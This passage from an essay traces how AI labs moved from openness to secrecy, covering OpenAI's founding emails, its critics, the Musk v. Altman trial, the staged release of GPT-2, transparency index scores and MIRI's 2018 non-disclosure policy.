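| December 2015 | OpenAI's launch announcement | Not mentioned |
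| December 2015 | Altman to Levy, for publication | Everything OpenAI develops will be available to everyone |
| January 2016 | Sutskever to Musk, Altman and Brockman, privately | Share now to recruit, and share less as AI gets closer |
| March 2016 | Brockman's draft reply to a fact-checker at Wired | Giving research away is best for now but might not be in the longer term |
| Later, with a staff of 60 | OpenAI's mission page | Formal processes will eventually keep some technologies private for safety |

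The founders therefore became more candid fairly soon. On the mission page, OpenAI also promised not to "keep information private for private benefit". Neither the page nor Brockman's draft mentioned recruitment as a reason for sharing. A researcher who turned down a higher salary because OpenAI published its work would probably have wanted to know how long its leaders expected to keep publishing.

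The private and public positions also differ on what people would receive. In the interview, people would be safe from a monopolist because they had powerful AIs of their own. In Sutskever's version, OpenAI would keep the science and share the "fruits". Those benefits may make people richer or healthier, but people can't use them to resist whoever owns the AI. Access to a finished system falls in between, because people can use it until the owner cuts them off. So a lab that closes as AGI approaches gives up most of the protection that Musk and Altman offered as the reason for openness, and people have to trust the lab instead.

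### How much the essay changed

The emails show that rationalist arguments could reach the people in charge quickly. Within about two weeks, Alexander's blog essay had gone through the head of DeepMind to the founders of OpenAI, and OpenAI's research director had answered it on its own terms, without calling hard takeoff a fantasy or complaining that Alexander misunderstood the technology.

But Altman had already raised the idea of withholding dangerous work in June and November, so it didn't come from Alexander. The January exchange added a schedule, which Alexander hadn't proposed. He had concluded that AI probably shouldn't be open source any more than nuclear weapons should, although the process he hoped for left room for some sharing. Sutskever accepted the reasoning about danger but postponed acting on it until it would no longer interfere with hiring.

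Alexander was frightened by competition between labs that were rushing. The founders didn't act on that part of his essay, which would have required an immediate sacrifice, and OpenAI became another competitor. OpenAI might well have arrived at a similar policy even if Hassabis had never sent the link, because the founders already intended to review risky releases and commercial pressure would later give them further reasons to become less open.

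### Critics of the public promise

People outside OpenAI didn't know about these emails, so they went on debating its public promise. In March 2016, Hibbard defended transparency in a reply to Alexander. He thought a hard takeoff unlikely because the winning project would already be using a giant computer fairly efficiently, so its AI couldn't multiply its resources overnight. The AI would also need knowledge, which takes time to acquire because it requires interacting with the world. He added that each neuron has more connections in larger mammal brains, so if AIs work like brains, rapidly adding neurons to them might be difficult too. An AI that grew this slowly would be hard to hide, and he expected governments to find and stop secret projects if enough voters demanded it.

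Hibbard also favoured openness, but for different reasons from Musk and Altman. He didn't expect many AIs of similar strength even in a slow takeoff, because he thought few organisations could afford the first human-level systems, and those that could would use them to earn money for further improvements. He wanted openness so that the public could supervise a few large AIs. He most feared that these AIs would slip persuasion into ordinary conversation on behalf of companies and politicians, and eventually control society. Alexander had trusted regulation to prevent that sort of exploitation, but Hibbard thought AI was so complex that companies would capture their regulators. He pointed to Volkswagen, which had used trade secrecy to hide what its emissions software did.

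Supervision of this kind may need less disclosure than Hibbard asked for. An inspector with access to the code could have caught Volkswagen without every other carmaker receiving a copy. Hibbard's question "how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" is harder to dismiss, because Alexander assumes in his story that he is. Hibbard also praised DeepMind for open-sourcing its work, unaware that about ten weeks earlier Hassabis had privately warned Musk against open-sourcing AI.

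In *Clopen AI*, published in August, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) looked for a compromise between complete openness and complete secrecy, since both seemed really bad to her. She agreed with Bostrom that labs should be open about strategic information, such as their goals and forecasts. On technical information, she considered papers and data safer to share than code, because other researchers often struggle to reproduce a result from the paper alone. She thought releasing all the code for an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it and it might copy itself across the internet. But a lab could publish the code for the AI's objective and withhold the code for pursuing it, so that outsiders could check the objective without learning how to build the system.

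This suits an AI whose goal is written down in one place better than it suits a language model. GPT-4 was trained to predict the next fragment of text, and nobody could work out from that objective how it would treat a user. Papers can also help rivals more than Krakovna expected, as Google's paper on the Transformer did. Her most practical suggestion was that the leading companies should agree on guidelines for what to share. She acknowledged that outsiders would struggle to verify how much a company was sharing, but saw little harm in setting out what people expected of it.

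Ben Hoffman made a harsher charge in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* in 2017. He thought DeepMind had once been far enough ahead to stop and check its work before doing anything really dangerous, but OpenAI had become a close competitor, leaving DeepMind less time. OpenAI's published results could also help other labs catch up. Even if neither lab's research was relevant to superintelligence, Hoffman thought OpenAI did harm by drawing attention away from alignment. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky ran, had just made its largest grant ever, to OpenAI, in exchange for a board seat for Karnofsky. The grant was larger than the funder's recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and two other safety organisations combined.

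Readers disputed almost every part of this. Several said the field had never been a contest between two labs, since Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and Google's other AI group, Google Brain, were all doing advanced research. Andrew Schreiber argued that DeepMind's Go program had done far more to start a race. AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 and then won 60 games in a row against other professionals, and he expected Asian governments to spend heavily on AI in response, whatever OpenAI did. Another commenter wrote that everyone they had spoken to who was close to OpenAI agreed it was open "in name only". Someone else noted that Sutskever and Brockman had both publicly said they wouldn't release dangerous work.

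Hoffman replied that this looked like "strategic ambiguity". He thought experts should object if OpenAI publicly promised something they considered harmful, even if insiders indicated that the lab didn't mean it. The emails have since shown that the founders did describe openness differently to the public and to one another, which supports his reading. They also support the commenter who said the name meant little.

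His charge about the race is about OpenAI's existence, and would stand even if the lab had published nothing. Later events partly support it. Achiam testified that when Musk told the staff in February 2018 that he was leaving, Musk seemed to want to race towards AGI because he feared that somebody else would misuse it. Achiam called this reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Achiam's colleagues, among them Dario Amodei, gave him a trophy for it. Amodei later founded Anthropic and Musk founded xAI, so two people who had left OpenAI were running rival labs.

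### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported his complaint that the company had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. On 5 March OpenAI published the January 2016 exchange with several other emails and argued that Musk had "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The quotation in the body of its post stopped just before the clause about recruitment. The sender's name stayed secret until the trial, when an unredacted exhibit identified Hassabis.

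The exchange supports OpenAI's narrow point well, since Musk read that the lab might stop sharing its science and agreed within minutes. It proves less about what OpenAI did later, because we can't tell from his "Yup" how close to AGI he thought the lab should be before it closed, or whether he would have accepted commercial reasons for closing. It also doesn't concern the main dispute in the case, which was about money. At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI wouldn't become a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

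The trial began in Oakland in late April. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported that the judge told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity and said that a federal court might one day hold a trial about those dangers. This instruction excluded the question behind the emails, whether openness near AGI would be dangerous.

OpenAI's lawyers used the exchange mainly to attack Musk's credibility. William Savitt put the "yup" email to him on the stand and asked whether xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of Grok, its AI model. "No, but it will," Musk said, according to the live coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. In her closing argument, Sarah Eddy told the jury that if Musk really believed AGI belonged in an open-source non-profit, he would have set up xAI as one. This is a fair challenge to his motives, but it has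 no bearing on what OpenAI owed to the researchers and members of the public who had believed the launch announcement.

KTVU reported from the trial's closing arguments that OpenAI had publicly amended its certificate in 2022 to remove the aim of open source, so as not to speed up its competitors. A lab might want to avoid speeding up competitors for safety, for profit or for both, but the mission page had ruled out secrecy for "private benefit".

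In October of the same year, Altman proposed to the board that OpenAI openly release a model about as capable as GPT-3, its language model from 2020, that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before Stability, a rival company, or anyone else did. Altman wrote in the email, which Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, that the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Bostrom had expected openness to bring more competitors to the frontier. Altman's plan suggests that a leading lab can also use openness to keep competitors away, by giving away an older model that a newcomer might have hoped to build a business on.

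On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. The verdict form, described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits, so the court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

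## How the leading labs came to publish less

OpenAI grew more secretive, and so did labs that had never promised openness. The jurors in Oakland didn't have to decide why OpenAI changed, and its founders' emails can't explain why the other labs did. Part of the reason is commercial, since even a lab that didn't care about safety would have good reasons to publish while it was small and to stop once it had a lot to sell.

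### What publishing is worth to a lab

Sutskever told Musk in 2016 that sharing was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Papers matter most to a lab with no products, which may not be able to match Google's salaries. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review for AI labs by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, notes that published findings can attract investors as well as talented staff.

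Bostrom added a benefit that economists call absorptive capacity. A company that does original research keeps the skill to understand and use other people's discoveries, so it has a reason to do research even if it can't keep the results to itself. His example of a company profiting from an idea it gives away was a mining company that finds a way to reach ore in its own deposits. Others can copy the technique, but the inventor still profits from its ore. A company with data centres or a social network is in much the same position when it publishes a cheaper way to run AI models.

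Giving software away can also make a company's own tools the standard. PyTorch, a framework for building AI models, began at Facebook, which released it for free. When Meta, Facebook's parent company, released a new model in October 2026, it could tell developers to customise the model with PyTorch, which many of them already knew.

Secrecy mainly protects income. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter argue that firms invest in new ideas partly because they expect a temporary monopoly on them. A rival that reads how a technique works can skip many of the failed experiments that led to it. Keeping the technique secret also preserves the lab's lead, however the lab intends to use that lead, and gives thieves less to work from. A lab that keeps its model's weights private can also cut off a customer who misuses the model, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

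Publishing can stop being worthwhile as a lab grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing gives a lab $20 million a year in easier hiring but costs it 5% of its sales because rivals catch up sooner. With sales of $10 million, the lab loses $500,000 and should publish. It breaks even when sales reach $400 million. At $10 billion, publishing costs it $500 million a year. The value of easier hiring will have grown too, but probably by less, because a rich lab can attract researchers with salaries and shares, and working at a famous one improves their reputations whether or not they publish.

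Training costs matter most when a lab decides whether to release a model's weights. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion training a model and expects to sell a billion units of output that each cost $1 to produce. It must charge $2 per unit to break even. If it releases the weights, any hosting company can sell the same output for little more than $1, and the lab can no longer recover its training costs by selling access.

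The effect of rising training costs on papers is less clear. Fewer readers can afford to use a published recipe, which makes publishing look safer, but those who can are the lab's main competitors.

These pressures were visible even when the field was at its most open. Bostrom observed in 2016 that many companies were more secretive than Google or Facebook, particularly those whose AI work was closer to practical applications.

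### OpenAI from the Charter to GPT-4

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 Charter that it would publish less, and gave only safety and security as reasons. In the same sentence, it said it expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. OpenAI's Jack Clark (2018) submitted the Charter with his testimony to Congress that April, shortly after the lab published it. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it would need "substantial resources" and had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence. So the lab planned to become the kind of organisation that has commercial reasons for secrecy, though it didn't give these as reasons for publishing less.

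That year OpenAI also made a quieter change to the mission statement in its annual tax return. Non-profits have to include one, and the tax authorities can use it to judge whether OpenAI is keeping to its mission. Willison (2026) compared the returns year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In 2016 OpenAI wrote that it wanted "to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It deleted this in 2018. The Charter's reasons don't explain the deletion well, because a lab can usually describe its plans without telling anyone how to build a dangerous system. But OpenAI may not have put much thought into a few words on a tax form.

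OpenAI first acted on its prediction in February 2019, with GPT-2, a language model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish a technical paper, the code for generating text and a model about a thirteenth of the size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing.

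These are fears of misuse, and they don't depend on AGI being close. But OpenAI also quoted the Charter and said the decision might be an early sign of the concerns it had predicted there. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew some researchers could reproduce the model, but expected the delay to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

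In May 2019 OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and gave the two largest versions to partners working on AI and security. It called this "staged release". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explained that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. To decide on each stage, the lab considered how easily people could use the model to write coherent text, whether there were signs of misuse, and how soon others would copy the model. It released the full model in November.

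Critics objected to how OpenAI had presented its worries. The digital rights group EFF wrote that the release strategy could have been much better, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. Outsiders couldn't test OpenAI's claims without access to the model, a problem OpenAI partly addressed in May by publishing about 250,000 text samples from each version.

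Altman now considers the worry misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing each new level of capability so that society can get used to it. This openness is limited, because people can find out what a system does by using it but don't learn how it works and can't run it themselves.

In 2020, OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3 that gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and a good deal about its training. But it kept the weights and sold access through an interface that let customers send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. In its announcement that June, OpenAI said that sales would help pay for research, that few organisations could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the service. OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights in stages, but it never released GPT-3's and instead licensed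 the model to Microsoft.

Methods were the last thing the labs stopped publishing. By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had amended its certificate so as not to speed up competitors, and it cited both competition and safety as reasons for saying almost nothing about how it had built the model. In an interview with The Verge the next day, Sutskever said competition was the more pressing reason at the time, because GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop and many others wanted to do the same. He expected safety to become more important later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly, and that open-sourcing AI made no sense if AGI was going to be extremely powerful.

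In 2023 Ilya Sutskever said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly. This goes further than his 2016 email to Musk, which didn't treat the early openness as a mistake. He also ranked competition above safety as a reason for publishing less. That ranking is good evidence about OpenAI's motives, because a company that wanted to look responsible would have put safety first.

### Restraint at Anthropic, delays at Google DeepMind

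Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark signed the GPT-2 announcement and helped found Anthropic two years later. According to Wasil and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. That reason is close to the Singularity Institute's earlier one, and Anthropic adopted it when it had little revenue to protect.

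That statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, also gives a more costly example. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap between the model and what was already public had narrowed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won the customers and fame that come with being first. Anthropic couldn't have known how large that advantage would be, but holding back a working product is hard to explain as a way of making money.

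Anthropic's policy on publication is harder to interpret, since a purely commercial lab would also keep its capabilities research secret. Its willingness to disclose other things is slight evidence that its motives aren't purely commercial. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared what thirteen AI companies told the public. It found that Anthropic gave enough information on some matters where OpenAI did not, while the reverse was true only of rewards for people who report flaws and the policy on keeping and deleting data.

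Google DeepMind had a longer tradition of publishing. But Wasil and colleagues recount that Hassabis, citing danger, suggested in an interview with TIME that the AI industry might have to stop openly publishing its findings. He compared some people in the field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material".

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to current and former staff, generative AI papers that the company considered strategic could be held for six months, and managers were especially reluctant to share work that competitors could use or that made Google's Gemini models look bad. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. A six-month delay suits a company that wants to sell a product before others copy it. Such a delay would also gain some time near AGI, but gaining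 time can't be a reason to suppress an unflattering comparison.

Wasil and colleagues suggested a way to restrict publication that might do less harm to researchers' careers. Labs would store time-stamped findings in private repositories and share them when there was a good reason to. A scientist could later prove that she had found something first, which would help preserve her credit, but she still couldn't show the work to a prospective employer.

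### Meta closes partway and opens again

Meta's executives had argued for open release longer and more loudly than executives at its American rivals. In April 2025 the company released Llama 4, an open-weight model, without a technical report. In July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases (*Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, 2025).

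About a year later Zuckerberg was emphasising a different danger, that a few companies, institutions or governments might control superintelligence. He warned against this in a long essay that Meta released on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small open model that runs on a personal computer. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) noted that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), he also asked for lower barriers to open models in the United States so they could compete better with Chinese ones.

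In the essay, Zuckerberg defended distillation, the practice of training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic had accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of distilling Anthropic's models. Zuckerberg argued that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. The principle is respectable, but it also benefits Meta, which has more to learn from its rivals' models than they have to learn from Meta's.

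In October Meta went further and released the weights of a large model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model for coding and other long tasks that can run on two desktop computers working together. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that it met the company's thresholds for release. Seven other companies offered access on the first day. The licence lets "many developers" use the model for free, which suggests that Meta expects some others to pay.

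Zuckerberg hadn't strictly contradicted himself, since a careful company can still release a model that passes its tests. But the models had become much more capable by 2026, so if the danger of advanced AI had been his main reason for caution in 2025, one would expect him to have become more cautious.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The labs' own explanations show what they wanted people to believe about a few prominent decisions. But since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies more broadly on how much they disclose, giving a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and what happens after release, such as who uses it and how the company responds to misuse. *The Foundation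 Model Transparency Index* (2023) presented the first edition as a way to track whether the industry as a whole, and particular developers, became more or less transparent.

| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers collected what was already public | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
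| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports and the researchers prepared six | 41 | 95 |

The average score rose by 21 points between the first two editions, but much of this came from the change of method. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers kept the same indicators but asked 19 companies to submit reports. The 14 that did could earn points for facts they had never published, and on average they disclosed something new on about 17 indicators. They released these facts within months of a request from academics, so they can't have considered them vital secrets, and some of the industry's silence in 2023 was probably neglect.

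The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. That year the researchers rewrote the indicators and added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which finished in the bottom half. Some earlier participants stopped cooperating. Anthropic and Mistral, a French lab, had submitted reports in 2024, but according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, the researchers had to prepare the two companies' reports themselves in 2025. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

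Wan and colleagues give the change in score for six companies that appeared in both editions:

| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Meta and Mistral account for 71% of the points lost by the six companies that appear in all three editions. The other four fell by an average of about seven points, which the new indicators might explain without any increase in secrecy. Meta's fall is better evidence of a real change because Meta submitted its own report both times. Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second of the six in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025.

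A few companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations to train its model, along with estimates of the energy used and carbon emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, although it still had one of the highest scores.

Releasing weights earns a company just one of the 100 points, so a lab can be open in the usual sense and still score badly. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release weights, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) warns against assuming that a company that shares its weights will be open about its practices.

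The Index doesn't measure how many research papers a lab publishes or how useful they are. A company could stop publishing research and keep most of its points by describing its data, customers and safety tests. The scores therefore reflect accountability to the public more than secrecy towards rivals about methods. They do show that labs had become, or remained, quiet about much more than their algorithms. Stanford HAI also reported that Google was late with the safety documents for Gemini 2.5, which led British lawmakers to question whether the company was keeping its public commitments.

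### Labs that still give away weights

Several large open releases besides Meta's came out in late 2026. Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Mistral isn't open about everything, though. It had withheld the weights of Medium 3, the model on which the 2025 Index scored it.

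The Chinese lab Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month and released its weights on 4 November. Before training, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the data to limit misuse. A lab that fears misuse can therefore take precautions other than withholding the weights.

On 1 December Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. Like Bostrom's mining company, Amazon stands to gain from openness, because it rents out computers on an enormous scale and people who use a free model still need machines to run it.

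Alibaba had released the weights of many of its Qwen models. But in mid-November it kept the weights of its new Qwen4-Max private and claimed that the model rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). A company that can charge as much as the leaders has more revenue to lose by giving its model away.

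Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) ranked models as of 1 September, and the top four were closed while the next four were open. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but the ranking came from an independent index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A lab slightly behind the leaders can't easily charge their prices, but giving away its weights at least wins it users and attention. It also makes it harder for other followers to charge. Altman had this effect in mind in 2022 when he proposed giving away an older type of model to discourage new competitors. In 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first since GPT-2, but kept its best ones closed.

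Even labs that release their models openly withhold some information. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. However, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, pointed to a public consortium in Switzerland that had released its model's weights, data and training code. The consortium had trained the model on public supercomputers, so it had no investors to repay.

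### Nearness to AGI, revenue or misuse

As AI improves, AGI gets closer, sales grow, and models become more useful to criminals, so we can't use the timing of the labs' decisions to tell the three explanations apart. But the explanations imply different things about which labs would publish less and what they would keep secret.

| | If nearness to AGI drives closure | If revenue does | If fear of misuse does |
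|---|---|---|---|
| Who closes | Labs at the frontier | Labs that live by selling access to their models | Labs whose models have dangerous skills |
| What they withhold first | Methods that would help a rival finish | Whatever would help a competitor sell the same thing | Weights, which nobody can recall |
| What they keep sharing | Safety research, goals and plans | Anything that attracts staff or customers, or sells another product | Papers, harmless models and supervised access |
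| When they reopen | When AGI looks further away | When openness becomes the better way to compete | When tests or experience show little danger |

Fear of misuse is the best explanation for why OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2. OpenAI had no product to protect, named specific abuses, published the paper but not the weights, and released the model after watching how people used the smaller versions. The same fear probably explains why Anthropic first limited Claude Mythos to vetted partners, since this meant giving up sales. It explains much less about why OpenAI kept details such as GPT-4's parameter count secret. Knowing a model's parameter count doesn't help a criminal write phishing emails, and few criminals could afford to train such a model.

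Nearness to AGI explains the secrecy around GPT-4 better. A lab that expects a dangerous race should hide its architecture and training methods, and Sutskever had planned to do so since 2016. But when he explained the decision, he gave competition as a bigger reason than safety. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is the strongest case for fear of a race as the motive, since the company gave up a commercial opportunity to avoid adding to one. However, it held the model back when AGI was further off and its sales were negligible, and it became one of the world's largest sellers of AI as AGI approached.

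Revenue explains more of the pattern, including the parts that the other two explanations don't fit well. Meta became more open as AI became more powerful, when it was behind and openness could help it catch up. Alibaba withheld weights when it believed it had a model as good as the leaders'. Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose far more than the rest. On data, computing and the other ingredients of a model, they scored around five times as many points on average in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, according to the project's website. Business customers probably ask more questions about a model than consumers do, so transparency helps these companies sell.

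Midjourney, an image-generation company that nobody expects to build AGI, tied with xAI for the lowest score in 2025, 14 out of 100. Neither company disclosed anything about its training data. Concern about lawsuits may explain that kind of silence better than concern about AGI does. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and a company that lists its sources helps other potential plaintiffs find out whether their work was used.

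A desire for profit can explain a lab that opens as well as one that closes, so this explanation risks fitting any outcome. It does make at least one testable prediction, that companies with something else to sell should be more willing to give models away. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, and Amazon fit this prediction. Google fits badly, because it has advertising, cloud computing and its own chips, yet still keeps the weights of its best Gemini models private. It may believe that those models threaten or protect its search business too directly to share, but one can always find a reason like this afterwards.

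The three motives can operate in the same company, and a manager who wants to protect sales may sincerely believe the safety argument for the same decision. Revenue and competition are the best general explanation for the secrecy about methods since 2023, while fear of misuse has had more influence on how and when labs release particular models. Concern about AGI clearly matters to some of the people in charge, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders held it before they had much to sell. But labs acting mainly on that concern would be more selective about what they kept secret. For example, Stanford HAI found the whole industry opaque about who uses its models and for what, though this information would hardly help a reckless rival build AGI.

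## MIRI's non-disclosure policy and the disputes that followed

MIRI was a research charity that lived on donations and had nothing to sell, so revenue can't explain its secrecy as it explains much of the labs'. In November 2018, three months before OpenAI withheld GPT-2, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results to itself. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous AI research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the policy would be useful if only because the field would see what happened to a group that tried it. The field has learned less than he might have hoped, because MIRI also withheld much of the evidence about whether its secrecy did more good than harm.

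### The rule and the reasons for it

MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, set out the policy in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). A result found at MIRI stayed inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI could also choose the audience, such as the general public, another closed safety group, or a project with good security and a commitment to the common good.

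According to one comment defending the policy, researchers could publish a result without much bureaucracy if everyone on the project thought it should obviously be public. An independent researcher funded by MIRI said the policy had no direct effect on them. They already avoided research they thought would increase the danger, and published most of the rest.

The secret results came largely from research MIRI began in 2017. Developers train modern AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors and produces systems that nobody fully understands. MIRI wanted a different foundation that people could understand from the start. Soares called the broader aim "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten he was confused about subtracting infinity from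 both sides of an equation, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By 20 he could think about it clearly, because later mathematicians had found better concepts and passed them on.

Better concepts for thinking about alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and Soares doubted that anyone could tell in advance which ones would. He compared two kinds of discovery:

- **Interval arithmetic** is a way of calculating with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a quantity lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This tells a programmer how large an error could be, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. If MIRI's insights were like this, it should share them as widely as possible.
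- **Probability theory** can't recognise a cat in a photograph, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. But researchers relied on it heavily when they developed machine learning. If MIRI's insights were like this, publishing them might lead to more powerful AI years later, in ways nobody had foreseen.

Since he couldn't tell which kind MIRI would find, he favoured delay, possibly for a very long time.

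Soares also noted that this worry would matter less if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI in 2018, because MIRI's ideas would then have had little time to influence how anyone built it. His point suggests the opposite timing from Bostrom and Sutskever, who thought a lab should share its research early and keep it secret later, but the two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of idea. A trick that makes training cheaper can help a rival within months, but a new foundation for the field might take ten years to make anyone's AI more capable. Publishing such a foundation could therefore bring AGI forward if AGI were 20 years away, but not if it were five. Soares wouldn't count on AGI being near, though, because his colleagues disagreed about when it would come.

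His next reason was psychological. MIRI's researchers knew that an idea about alignment might turn out to help capabilities, and many of them shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. They said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The policy let them put off worrying about an idea's safety until somebody wanted to publish it. This is plausible, but the evidence is what researchers said about their own thinking. MIRI had also helped to create the fear that the policy relieved, by encouraging researchers to treat ideas as dangerous until proven harmless.

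Finally, writing takes time. Soares compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood much about electromagnetism but could convey it only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed it into a few equations. Soares saw little point in urging people to read the notebooks before anyone had found the equations, especially since practising AI researchers made no use of MIRI's earlier theories. But Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had kept his notebooks private until he could formalize his ideas himself, physicists might have waited much longer for the equations.

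### The costs Soares expected

Soares listed five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, since fewer people could try collaborating with it first.
- Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without its insights.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors, remote scholars and other outsiders.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
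- Keeping secrets would take effort and have social costs.

He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He planned to reduce the first through active recruiting, wasn't very worried about the second, and thought MIRI would probably experience the other three in full. The Singularity Institute had faced similar drawbacks before 2012, when it was less able to bear them. By 2018 MIRI had more money and thought other organisations were better placed to win people over.

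Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*. Readers were mostly sympathetic but found a few problems. Ben Pace considered the policy sensible for a pure research group but very bad for building a field. David Manheim said that people working on defense against biological weapons faced the same difficulty, because discussing a danger publicly may give somebody the idea. Donald Hobson pointed out that a talented student who might join MIRI in five years was probably reading its papers now, to learn the subject and gauge their own ability. Even rough notes would help such a reader. Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on limiting how much an AI changes the world, understood the decision but said it would be frustrating to spend years rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

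The loss of donors was smaller than Soares had feared. MIRI's spending rose from just over $3.75 million in 2018 to just over $7.4 million in 2020. It received about $6.4 million in 2020, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. A secretive charity can do well with one or two large funders because they can ask for private briefings, whereas somebody who gives $100 has to rely on what the charity publishes. The number of first-time donors fell by 27% in 2018, but the policy was in force for only the last few weeks of that year, and a cryptocurrency boom had made 2017 unusually good for donations.

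### What came of the research

MIRI kept publishing some work, mostly from its older mathematical programme. At the start of 2018 Scott Garrabrant, who led that programme, had predicted how much progress it would make public during the year, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest. MIRI later reported how the published results compared:

| Subject | Predicted | Actual |
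|---|---|---|
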